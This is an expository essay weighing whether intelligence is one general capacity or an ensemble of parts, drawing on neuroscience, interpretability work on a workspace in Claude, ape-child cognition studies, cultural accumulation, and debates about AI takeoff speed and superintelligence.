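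Yudkowsky divided human thought into five layers, each built on the one below, and illustrated them by asking readers to imagine a triangular light bulb. The bottom layer is neurons, or program code in an AI. The second is senses such as vision, which are largely built in. The third is concepts, such as "triangular" and "light bulb", which people learn from experience and store in memory for reuse. The fourth is thoughts, which combine concepts for a particular occasion, as when Yudkowsky pictured the bulb as a glass pyramid and then rounded its edges because sharp glass cuts people. The fifth is deliberation, a series of thoughts such as those involved in designing a lamp for the corner of a room.

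Yudkowsky believed that AI researchers had failed partly because they left out the lower layers of intelligence. He compared them to programmers who don't know how addition works and try to store every answer, which would take 18 billion billion entries for pairs of 32-bit numbers. He also blamed "physics envy", the search for a single simple principle behind intelligence. The success of neural networks is partial evidence against his view, since engineers never had to design concepts or thoughts by hand. But a trained network may still contain something like his layers.

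Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, describes how the specialised parts communicate. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the brain as a set of processors that mostly work separately and without awareness. The workspace selects one piece of information and makes it available to all of them. Someone who smells smoke can say so, remember where the extinguisher is and walk to the door, although different parts of the brain handle speech, memory and movement. The workspace holds very little at a time, which may be why people concentrating on something else can fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit.

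A shared workspace would make an ensemble of specialised modules much easier to connect. Twenty modules would need 190 links to exchange information directly with one another, but only 20 if each read from and wrote to a workspace in a common format. Neuroscientists disagree about whether global workspace theory explains consciousness, but a workspace would save as many links in a machine that wasn't conscious.

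### Evidence from brains

Damage to one region of the visual cortex can leave an adult unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects. Much more rarely, someone loses the ability to recognise objects but not faces. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* treats these cases as strong evidence that people lack a general method even for recognising what they see. It adds that six-month-old babies tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but are better with human faces by nine months. That finding fits a general learner just as well, since most babies get far more practice with human faces. It is also unclear how specialised the face region is, because Yudkowsky cites research suggesting that it helps people acquire fine visual expertise of any kind.

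A brain region's function also depends on the signals it receives. Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that signals from their eyes reached the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. Cells there began to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets behaved as if they could see with that part of the cortex. In people blind from birth, the visual cortex can take on other tasks, such as reading Braille. In 2000, Roy Hamilton and colleagues described a blind woman who could no longer read Braille after strokes damaged her visual cortex on both sides, although her sense of touch seemed otherwise unchanged.

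These cases suggest that different regions of the cortex learn in similar ways and become specialised through what they learn. They don't show that any region can learn anything. The ferrets' rewired cortex had a less orderly map of angles than a normal visual cortex, and reading Braille and seeing both involve shapes in space.

Other regions help with almost any difficult task. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2013), in *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex*, scanned people during tasks that ranged from arithmetic to ignoring distractions. The same regions became more active when the tasks became harder, and they often lay beside regions that responded to only one kind of material. Studying brain injuries can show that a region is necessary, which a scan can't. In a 2010 study of 80 patients, Alexandra Woolgar, John Duncan and colleagues found that patients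 with more damage to these regions had lost more fluid reasoning. These regions could carry out the executive processes in process overlap theory.

If one general capacity produced most intelligent behaviour, training it should help with nearly every task. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) combined the results of many experiments on working memory training. People improved at tasks like those they had practised, but there was no convincing improvement in reasoning, reading or arithmetic. This is evidence that training does not transfer easily in people, but it is weaker evidence about whether the mind relies on one general mechanism, because the training may have taught people tricks for the practised tasks without increasing their working memory.

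### Evidence from trained networks

The success of the transformer with text, images and sound supports the compact hypothesis about how networks learn, but not necessarily about what they contain after training. Researchers have found both specialised and shared mechanisms in trained networks.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a workspace inside Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models represent concepts as patterns of activity spread over many units. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated which pattern would make the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later, on average over a thousand prompts. At most a few dozen of these patterns are strongly active at once, and the researchers call the combinations they form the "J-space".

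The researchers then tested whether changing these patterns changed Claude's answers. When they asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" appeared, although neither the question nor the answer contained the word. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Similar replacements produced the answer that fit the new concept in 70% of trials on a set of 50 such questions. In a related experiment, the J-space carried only 10% to 15% of the variation in the model's representation of the unspoken concept, but replacing that part alone changed the answer in 61% of trials. Replacing everything else changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also kept the new concept out of the J-space.

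The same pattern can serve several purposes. When researchers replaced Claude's pattern for "France" with the one for "China", its answers about the country's capital, language and continent changed. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such replacements worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Some patterns also serve more than one language. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model represented the English word "big" before answering in Chinese.

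Other abilities seem to bypass the J-space. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Claude also counts the characters in a line to decide where to break it. The count didn't appear in the J-space while Claude was only breaking lines, but it did when someone asked for the number.

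In a summary of the research, Anthropic reported that Claude still interacted normally when it could not use its J-space, but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery of the J-space a landmark because it provides a version of their theory that researchers can test mechanically, part by part. They also note that nobody designed the workspace or explicitly trained the model to have one. They are not entirely disinterested, since Anthropic invited them to comment and, according to its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, their theory inspired much of the work. They also point out important differences from the brain. The J-space lacks the loops that keep information active in the brain, and it uses the same units as the model's other representations, whereas their theory predicts special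 workspace neurons.

A more important difference for the ensemble hypothesis, which Gurnee and colleagues mention themselves, is that the model has no obviously separate processors for the workspace to connect. They found a shared medium for flexible reasoning and some automatic processes that work without it, but not a neat set of modules.

Research on transfer is also mixed. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) cites a study by Hu and colleagues of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. The models improved a lot in the subject they practised, but the gains in other subjects were inconsistent and often disappeared. By contrast, Google DeepMind's 2023 robot-control model, RT-2, applied knowledge from text and pictures on the web to a robot's actions. It could pick up a toy dinosaur when asked for the extinct animal, even though its robot data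 had never taught it that idea, but it didn't learn any new movements from the web.

### How a simple rule can build an ensemble

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text and comparing its prediction with the actual word. For each of the model's billions of numbers, the training program calculates whether raising or lowering it slightly would have made the correct word more likely. It then changes all the numbers a little in the direction that helps and repeats the process with more text. This procedure has no separate rules for facts about spiders, for Spanish or for line breaks.

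A single training rule can produce separate mechanisms for different tasks. Counting characters helps a model predict line breaks, so training gradually strengthens the parts of the network that can count. Predicting the answer to a question about spiders requires different changes. If two tasks need the same intermediate result, training can build one mechanism that both use, as with the concept of "big" in English and Chinese. A rule short enough to fit on a page therefore produces a complicated set of mechanisms with some shared parts.

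The two hypotheses are therefore partly compatible, because the way a mind learns could be compact while the abilities it acquires form an ensemble. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* suggests that people have some general machinery for learning, which builds specialised circuits for skills like chess and the piano. It still classes people as ensembles, because its classification is based on the mechanisms people use once they have learned a skill.

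A simple rule may be inefficient, however. Natural selection is simple and has produced eyes, hearts and brains, but it took hundreds of millions of years. The compact hypothesis requires efficiency, so a short training program is not enough to prove it. Efficiency may also depend on what the mind already contains. A comment on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suggests that people can learn very different skills, but perhaps only when they translate the subject into a form their brains already handle well. For example, a graph turns a table of numbers into a shape.

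This view would explain why some improvements transfer and others don't, since how far an improvement spreads would depend on which part of the system it changed. A better learning rule or a larger network affects everything the model learns, which fits the finding that larger models tend to have higher general scores. Extra practice in mathematics mostly changes how the model does mathematics, and helps elsewhere only where other subjects use the same mechanisms.

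### Whether irreducible constraints are separate engineering problems

Bakshi argues for a much stronger form of pluralism. The paper lists 23 "structural constraints" on general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. It examines six in detail: connecting symbols to the things they refer to, reasoning about causes, having a body, passing on culture, taking part in institutions, and dealing with other agents' incentives. The other 17 are provisional. Bakshi claims that none of the constraints reduces to any other, so neither a single advance in design nor larger models alone can produce AGI.

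The argument extends one that Fodor made in 1974 about sciences such as economics and psychology. Coins, shells and entries in a bank's computer can all be money. No shared physical property makes them money, so we can't translate the laws of economics into the laws of physics. Bakshi argues that we likewise can't restate a fact about incentives as a fact about how symbols connect to things.

Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that engineers must solve each problem separately. Fodor's argument is about translating the terms of one science into those of another, and it allows a single physical change to have effects that both sciences describe. A stroke can take away both someone's understanding of causes and their legal capacity to sign a contract, although no lawyer could define that capacity in terms of blood vessels. One process can also supply several abilities, as when children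 learn about causes, promises and other people's motives with the same brain over the same years. If an ability can exist in many physical forms, engineers may even have more ways to build it.

Bakshi relies mainly on a weaker claim, that a complete explanation of one constraint would not explain another. But engineers can produce an ability without being able to explain it. For example, training produced the J-space without anyone at Anthropic needing to understand workspaces.

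The paper's evidence is also too weak to support its conclusion. Bakshi says that progress in language models has not led to progress in controlling bodies, but RT-2 is at least a partial counterexample. Hu and colleagues studied transfer between subjects, but not transfer from, say, reasoning to taking part in institutions. Bakshi also points to the drop in scores when the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles replaced ARC-AGI-1, but scores on ARC-AGI-3 also started very low, then rose steeply within months.

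Some abilities do seem to need separate work. In the ten-ability profile, GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4 at mathematics but no better at storing long-term memories. Bakshi's list includes a related gap, which is that models can't keep revising what they have learned as they meet new evidence. This gap is a good candidate for a separate engineering problem because it has barely improved as other abilities have. Other items on the list are harder to judge as engineering problems. For example, whether a machine can be a party to a contract depends partly on the law. Bakshi also acknowledges that the paper doesn't establish how hard each constraint would be to meet, and that some constraints may be versions of others.

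Bakshi offers predictions that could prove the thesis wrong. One is that progress in connecting symbols to things won't carry over to causal reasoning. Bakshi would count this prediction as refuted if scores on the two correlated above 0.7 across at least ten families of models. But the correlation could be high because the same companies worked hard on both, or low because companies put different amounts of effort into each. A more direct test would be to train one copy of a model to connect words with objects, train another copy for just as long on something unrelated, and compare their causal reasoning.

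## How much of human intelligence comes from culture

Modules, workspaces and learning rules are parts of a single mind, but people get most of their abilities from other people. A student who can do long division learned it from others and probably could not have invented it. Bakshi's list of constraints includes passing on culture, and some psychologists think that culture explains most of the difference between people and other apes. If so, the gap between a chimpanzee and an engineer is a poor guide to what a better brain or machine could do by itself.

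### How culture accumulates

Cumulative culture is knowledge and skill that grows over generations because people build on what they copy. Suppose a woman learns to weave a fish trap. Her niece copies it but narrows the mouth so fewer fish escape. The niece's pupils copy the narrower trap, and one of them weaves it from a tougher reed. After twenty such steps, the village may have a trap that no villager could have designed from scratch, although no step took unusual intelligence.

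The process needs accurate copying. If each person teaches one pupil, and each pupil learns the skill properly with probability $p$, the average number of people who have the skill before the chain breaks is

$$1 + p + p^2 + p^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-p}$$

That is 10 people when $p$ is 90%, 20 when it is 95%, and 100 when it is 99%. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay about how suddenly AI might improve, uses the step from 90% to 95% to illustrate research by Lewis and Laland, which suggests that culture becomes far more useful as copying gets more accurate. When a skill lasts twice as long, people also have twice as long to improve it.

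A large population also helps preserve skills. If only one learner in ten can master a difficult skill, a village with 20 learners has a 12% chance that none of them will. With 100 learners, the chance is about one in 38,000. Tools and writing also protect skills, because they store knowledge outside people's heads and can outlast a generation in which nobody practises the skill. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whose view Bakshi adopts, argues that the "collective brain", not the individual mind, adapts intelligently to the world.

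Culture may also change how individuals think. Moll and Tomasello (2007) argue that regularly taking part in cooperative, cultural activities leads children to build uniquely powerful ways of representing things. Written numbers are a plausible example, since someone who has learned them can do sums too long to hold in mind.

Other apes also have traditions. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* recounts the primatologist Christophe Boesch's complaint about a double standard. Researchers wanted proof that ape traditions spread through imitation or teaching, he said, but nobody asked for such proof about people. Still, most researchers who study wild apes accept that humans are by far the most cultural primates.

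### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared two explanations of the human advantage over other apes. If people simply have more general intelligence, they should do better on every kind of test. If their main advantage is an early talent for learning from others, then at some age children should be ahead of apes on social tasks but no better at dealing with objects. The researchers tested children at two and a half, when they have been talking for about a year but have not yet learned to read or do arithmetic.

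The researchers tested 105 German children, 106 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. Each child or ape spent three to five hours on the 16 tasks, over several days. In one physical task, the experimenter hid a reward and then moved the hiding places around. In the social learning task, she demonstrated how to solve a problem with a simple but not obvious solution.

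| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Tracking a reward that changes place | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Using a noise to find a reward | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Following a person's cue to a reward | 84% | 63% | 65% |
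| Pointing to get a reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for taking part in culture, which later help children acquire other cognitive skills.

Much of the children's lead over the chimpanzees on the social tests comes from copying. The social score averages three scales, which cover social learning (copying), communication and understanding other minds. Without the social learning scale, the lead would fall from 38 points to 20. That is still a large lead, and copying is the skill the theory is about, but the social learning scale contained only three problems.

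The tie on physical tasks is also less clear than it looks, because subjects could score points by guessing on 90% of those tasks and on only a third of the social ones. Guessing makes differences in ability look smaller. Suppose a child knows the answer to 80% of the questions in a two-choice task and an ape knows 40%. If both guess the rest, they will average 90% and 70%, so the 40-point gap shrinks to 20. But guessing can't explain why chimpanzees beat the children at using a stick and at tracking a moving reward.

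Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the human speciality might instead be understanding hidden causes of every kind, including other people's thoughts. The children did better than the apes on the three causal tasks that didn't involve using a tool, such as inferring from a noise where the reward was. A general ability to understand hidden causes would be closer to Koenigshofer's mechanism for learning about causes than to a purely social talent, and it would affect more kinds of thinking.

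The most serious criticism is that the groups differed in much more than species. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, include this experiment among nine studies with similar flaws. The children were two years old and the apes were between three and 21. The experimenters recruited the two groups differently and tested the apes in cages. Above all, the children had spent their lives among people who point at things and hand them over, which is good preparation for a test about following human cues. The sanctuary apes had grown up in close contact with human carers, but not in a human family. In an earlier study of pointing, Leavens found that the only two apes with a human upbringing, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, performed about as well as the children.

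Two apes are a small sample, but if the result is right, their upbringing gave them some of the same social skills that humans have. That would weaken the claim that evolution gave humans these particular skills and strengthen the claim that culture matters. It wouldn't explain why apes raised by people still end up far behind human adults.

According to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, other researchers have since given some or all of the tests to ten more primate species and another group of chimpanzees. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* cites similar results for bonobos, which did about as well as children on physical tasks and worse on social ones. But it also found that ravens did about as well as great apes, and *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found much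 the same for 18 macaques and baboons, though monkeys have far smaller brains than apes. Either brain size matters little for these skills or the tests are too easy to show what a bigger brain can do. If the tests can't distinguish a baboon from a chimpanzee, similar scores for chimpanzees and toddlers are weak evidence that the two have equal general ability.

The result also depends on the children's age. In another experiment, subjects had to retrieve an out-of-reach peanut from a tube by adding water until it floated. *Comparing the Performances of Apes (Gorilla gorilla, Pan troglodytes, Pongo pygmaeus)* reports that chimpanzees and orangutans did better than four-year-olds but worse than children of six and eight. The comparison is rough, because the apes had several attempts and had to spit the water into the tube, while the children had one attempt and a pitcher. Older children have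 had more exposure to culture and also have more mature brains, so either could explain their better performance.

### An enlarged primate brain

The human brain is about three times the size of a great ape's. Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain*, argued that its cells are otherwise as expected in a primate brain of that size. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the expected mass for its number of neurons, and the expected ratio of neurons in the cerebral cortex to neurons elsewhere. It stands out among primates only for its total number of neurons. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* cites an estimate that people have about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans.

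The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from Azevedo (2009), who described humans as "just scaled-up, large primates" in the cellular make-up of their brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the study used only four brains, all from men, with counts between 79 and 95 billion. The only other study he could find used the same method on five women's brains and found an average of 67 billion, with no overlap between the two sets of counts. He also doubts scaling laws built on such numbers. The comparison with apes still holds fairly well. If 86 billion is three times an ape's count, 67 billion is about 2.3 times, and both differences are modest compared with the difference in what humans and apes have built.

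But we can learn little from a brain's total neuron count alone. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number. About 251 billion were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, and only about 6 billion were elsewhere. Even counting the neurons in each region doesn't show how they connect. The evidence therefore supports the claim that human brains contain more of the usual primate material, but it doesn't settle whether evolution also rewired them in important ways.

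### From apes to machines

Some people infer from this that AI could improve very suddenly. In a written debate with Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the human impact on the world. Natural selection had time to add only a few genes, yet brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals turned out to be general enough to design nuclear power plants. He concluded that a small change in the design of a mind can add many abilities at once, and that AI researchers might come across such a change too.

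This argument works only if the change in brains was small, and the neuron counts give some support for that. The 95% is a guess, though, because nobody knows how to measure shares of brain technology. The argument also works only if the change in brains caused the change in power. People with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without writing, metal or cities, so the brain alone was clearly not enough. Exposure to culture isn't enough either, since apes raised in human culture don't learn engineering. Human power seems to have required both a brain that could absorb culture and a long time for culture to accumulate.

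The cultural explanation only partly refutes Yudkowsky's argument. If a slightly better ability to copy allowed culture to build up, then a small change in brains did have an enormous effect, after a delay. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* uses the figures on copying to make this point, and counts it in favour of rapid progress in AI. The explanation matters more for whether the same thing could happen again. Our ancestors became able to use a source of knowledge that other apes could hardly use. Language models have learned from human writing since they were first built, so developers have already taken much of that step, though a future model might use the same writing far better.

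Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a different reply in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would itself transform the world. Humans look like a counterexample, since nothing halfway between a chimpanzee and a person had half of our impact. In a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he attributed this to what evolution selected for. A chimpanzee's survival depends little on making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Human intelligence greatly benefits groups, but selection acts on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology, science and culture could therefore have gone untried for millions of years. AI companies, by contrast, are always trying to make their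 systems more useful, so he expects usefulness to rise more smoothly.

Christiano gives a probability of 50% to his first premise, that such simple changes existed, and stresses that his numbers are rough. A few thousand years of deliberate breeding might well produce chimpanzees with useful cultural skills. On the other hand, chimpanzees help one another, even though helping, like teaching, benefits others and leaves the individual worse off. If evolution could overcome that obstacle for helping, perhaps by starting with relatives, it is odd that it never did so for teaching. Culture may be of little use to an animal until its other abilities are good enough, or skills such as learning a language may be too complex to evolve without those abilities.

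He gives his second premise, that AI developers won't overlook anything similar, only a 30% chance of being true. Developers can miss important ideas for years, as when most of the field gave up on neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their critique, *Perceptrons*. They may also do what evolution did, by training systems on whatever is easy to measure and hoping that other abilities follow.

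Yudkowsky conceded in the debate that progress should look somewhat different when people are aiming for generality. But he objected that Christiano had given a reason to disregard the human example and had then treated smooth progress as the default without evidence for it. That was a fair objection in 2021. Since then, companies have sold several generations of language models that were useful despite serious gaps, such as GPT-5's inability to store long-term memories. As the essay had suggested, this may be because people can fill in for whatever an AI system can't do, whereas an animal in the wild has to do everything for itself. The history so far fits Christiano's view better, though a jump could still come later.

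AI development may also differ from human evolution in other ways, since *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that the sudden human rise had causes specific to evolution. One such cause may be access to food. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that other apes can't get enough energy to support more neurons, and that our ancestors somehow escaped this limit. If so, a good brain design may have existed long before our ancestors could get enough energy for a bigger version. AI developers also face limits on computing power and electricity, but they can buy more of both in stages.

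### Comparing machines with societies

If human achievements are collective, comparing an AI system with one person may seem unfair. An opinion article published by The Conversation in February 2026 calls this comparison a category error. It argues that people think as members of groups, with a shared language, shared methods and institutions such as peer review, while AI systems process information in isolation, and concludes that claims about AI surpassing human intelligence are "more hype than insight".

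The description of people is right, but the best comparison for a machine depends on what we want to know. An employer choosing between a machine and an applicant should compare the machine with one person who has the usual tools. Someone asking whether machines could run a research programme without people should compare them with a laboratory or a whole scientific field. A machine could far exceed every individual in nearly all domains and still be less capable than the world's physicists working together. Writers on superintelligence do allow for a collective form of it. Even a comparison with one person includes culture, because a person who sits a mathematics exam uses notation and methods that other people took centuries to develop, and a language model learned them from the same tradition.

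Machines can acquire this inheritance much faster than people can. Every medical student must learn anatomy from the beginning, but a developer can train one model and run thousands of copies. The copies are exact, so $p$ in the earlier calculation would be 1 and the chain would never break.

Sharing new discoveries takes more work, because one copy doesn't automatically know what another has just learned. It can read the other's notes, or the developer can train the next model on records from all the copies. The article is wrong to imply that AI systems must work in isolation, because developers can connect them so that they exchange messages and check each other's results. But it also says that groups outperform their best members when they combine different perspectives. The need for different perspectives is a real problem for copies of one model, which may all make the same mistake and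 then confirm it for one another.

The inheritance is also incomplete. About 80% of online content is in ten of the more than 7,000 languages people speak, and many practical skills have never been written down. The supply of good human writing is finite, and according to the article, models trained on other models' output will amplify the errors in it. That risk is smaller for proofs and computer programs, because software can often check that they are correct before they are used for training.

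Adding to the stock of knowledge can involve delays that inheriting it does not. A thousand copies of an AI might suggest a thousand new drugs in an afternoon, but a trial that follows patients for two years would still take two years, plus the time needed to approve it and recruit patients. Yudkowsky made a similar point about vaccines in his debate with Christiano. Researchers could already design one in a day, so designing one in an hour would hardly help while the other stages took so much longer. Mathematics and software have fewer such delays, so copies working in those fields could build on one another's work much faster than people can.

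## How machines could exceed human abilities, part by part

Most people who try to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads know the method but fail because they forget one digit while working on the next. A calculator stores every digit, so it gets the answer right. Many people who expect superintelligence reason similarly that if intelligence has parts, and biology limits how good each part can be in people, engineers could build something more intelligent by making parts without those limits.

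### Limits that come from biology

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), the AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala listed several biological limits on human intelligence. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and the brain needs a lot of energy. Nerve signals are slow, and the channels that produce them are unreliable. As brains grow, wiring takes up a larger share of the space. These limits don't depend on how useful extra intelligence would be, so Sotala saw no obvious reason why the benefits should stop at the level human biology happens to allow.

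Natural selection favours a bigger brain only while the benefits outweigh the extra food it needs and the more dangerous births it causes, so the fact that people didn't evolve to be more intelligent doesn't show that more intelligence wouldn't be worthwhile. AI companies face different costs and might benefit from going much further, even if each improvement helps less than the last. Sotala accepts that returns may have been diminishing all along.

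Within the human range, at least, more ability keeps helping. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people identified between 1972 and 1997. Sotala reports that 3.8% of those in the bottom quarter of the top 1% earned patents, compared with 7.5% in the top quarter and 19% in a group selected at one in 10,000. The figure for the general population is about 1%. The share with tenure at a top-50 American university rose more steeply, from 0.4% in the bottom quarter to 3% in the top quarter. But universities have a limited number of posts, so being only slightly better can be enough to win one. Patents are better evidence because one person's patent usually doesn't prevent another's.

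The argument is weaker for parts that can't be improved just by adding more of something. Bostrom's 2014 book puts human working memory at only four or five items, but Sotala points out that adding memory chips to a computer simulating a human brain would not enlarge the simulated person's working memory. People may differ in working memory partly because some are better at separating relevant from irrelevant information. In Duncan's experiment, people who ignored the sign could still repeat the instruction, so more storage would not have helped them. Besides buying storage, engineers would have to design or train a good way of using it.

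### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

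A mind that ran 10,000 times faster than a person could do four years of doctoral work in three and a half hours, if the work consisted only of thinking. If it wrote to a colleague and got a reply a day later, the wait would seem like 27 years.

Large organisations already resemble a weak collective superintelligence. James Bach argued in 2010 that companies, governments and universities are intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, and that AGI would make them stronger but not fundamentally different. Sotala replied in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) that an organisation can add people but can't make them think faster or give them new mental abilities. Organisations also become less efficient as they grow, and small interest groups can take over their goals.

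Quality is harder to describe, because we can't give examples of thoughts that nobody can have. Bostrom compares it to the difference between people and animals that can't acquire human abilities even when "intensely trained by human instructors". A chimpanzee probably wouldn't become an engineer even with a thousand years or a thousand companions. In the later paper, Sotala interprets quality as learning. From the same few observations, a better mind learns to predict more accurately which of its actions will achieve its goals.

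Whether intelligence is one thing or many affects the three forms differently. Engineers can run a mind faster, or make copies of it, without knowing what its parts are. Faster hardware could speed up every part of a mind, even if the mind were made of a thousand specialised tricks. To make a mind better in quality, engineers have to improve the right parts or find a training method that does so. The ensemble hypothesis is therefore a reason to expect slow progress in quality, but not in speed or numbers.

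### Hardware advantages

In Bostrom's comparison, a neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, or ten million times faster. Nerve signals travel at up to about 120 metres a second, and light travels at 300 million. If the parts of a mind had to exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds, each signal would have five milliseconds to travel. A biological mind could then be at most 60 centimetres wide, while an electronic one could be up to 1,500 kilometres wide.

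These figures compare components, and thinking doesn't speed up by the same factor. A person who recognises a friend in half a second has time for at most 100 neural steps in a row, so the brain must carry out many operations in parallel. A language model needs billions of arithmetic operations for each word. Still, a small advantage in speed adds up. Sotala calculates that a mind 10% faster than its rival would gain more than a month every year.

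Recent growth in computing power has come mostly from adding processors that work at the same time. This helps only with work that can be divided. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction $f$ of a job can be shared among $n$ processors, the job runs faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}$$

If 95% of the work can be shared, 1,000 processors finish it about 20 times faster than one would, and adding more can't raise the speedup above 20 times. But extra processors can also solve a bigger problem in the same time. Sotala suggests that they might give a digital mind something like a larger working memory, which would let it pursue more lines of thought and consider more in each decision.

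Nobody knows how much computing power a human-level mind needs. The estimates in Sotala's 2012 survey range from $10^{11}$ operations a second for an efficient design to $10^{25}$ for a detailed imitation of a brain. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that the laws of physics would allow a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter to perform about $10^{40}$ operations a second, a million billion times the highest estimate. Nobody knows how to build such a computer, but the physical limit on computation is evidently far above the human level.

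### Copying, editing and sharing skills

Copies of a digital mind would be much quicker to produce than trained people, and Sotala adds that they might cooperate better. People in large groups are tempted to let others do the work because each person's contribution makes so little difference. Minds without self-interest would not have this problem, but being identical isn't enough to prevent it. Two copies of a selfish person would both want the last seat in a lifeboat, so designers would have to give the copies a shared goal.

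Digital minds can also run improved software. Between 1988 and 2003, performance on one production-planning problem improved by a factor of about 43 million, roughly 1,000 from better hardware and 43,000 from better algorithms. This was a precisely defined problem, and we can't assume that a whole mind would improve as much. More speculatively, designers could give a mind an entirely new sense. Yudkowsky has imagined one for computer code, which would let a mind see that two differently written programs do the same thing, as people see that a blue cup is still blue in yellow light.

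If one mind learned a skill, others might be able to install it without practising. Most of these advantages depend on how easy it is to understand and change a mind. Sotala therefore thinks that improvement might be slow if intelligence is a collection of special tricks.

Developers of present AI systems already have some of these advantages.

| Advantage | What present systems have | What remains hypothetical |
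|---|---|---|
| Speed | Reading and writing text much faster than people | Doing all human thinking thousands of times faster |
| Copying | Thousands of exact copies of one trained model | Large groups of copies that reliably correct one another's mistakes |
| Memory | Far more stored text than anyone could memorise | Learning continuously from years of experience |
| Editing | Researchers can replace one concept inside a model and change its answers | Reliably redesigning whole parts of a mind |
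| Sharing skills | A trained add-on that works with any copy of the same model | Moving a skill between minds with different designs |
| Avoiding human weaknesses | No tiredness or boredom | Freedom from the biases in human writing |

A commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies uses the name "Decisive Advantage Thesis" for the claim that such advantages would be significant and possibly decisive. The table supports "significant" better than "decisive". The advantages developers have already achieved come mostly from running a finished mind on computers, while most of the missing ones involve making the mind itself learn or reason better.

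### Expertise as patterns and simulation

Sotala's 2017 paper examines how better parts could improve a mind's expertise. Drawing on psychologists such as Gary Klein and Anders Ericsson, he divides expertise into two components. The first is mental representations, which are learned patterns that experts use to recognize what a situation means and what usually works. The second is the ability to combine these patterns to simulate what might happen in a situation the expert has never met.

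Klein described a fire lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was hotter than such a small fire should have made it, yet it was also strangely quiet for that much heat. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. He later attributed his decision to extrasensory perception, but Klein argues that the scene didn't match the pattern the lieutenant had learned for kitchen fires. With more time, the lieutenant might have worked out that a fire below the floor would explain everything he had noticed.

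People need feedback to learn such patterns. In 1992, the psychologist James Shanteau listed weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters among the experts who perform well, and stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts among those who perform badly. Weather forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day and soon find out whether they were right, whereas intelligence analysts face a different problem each time and may never find out. Daniel Kahneman and Klein add that the field must have stable patterns to learn. Stockbrokers can learn little about the future prices of individual shares, however much feedback they get.

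Sotala thinks machines could improve on both components. They can find patterns that people miss. For example, software that analysed people's Facebook "likes" described their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends did. A field can also become more predictable as its methods improve. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed a good theory of the atmosphere, so better methods might also be possible in some fields where experts now do badly.

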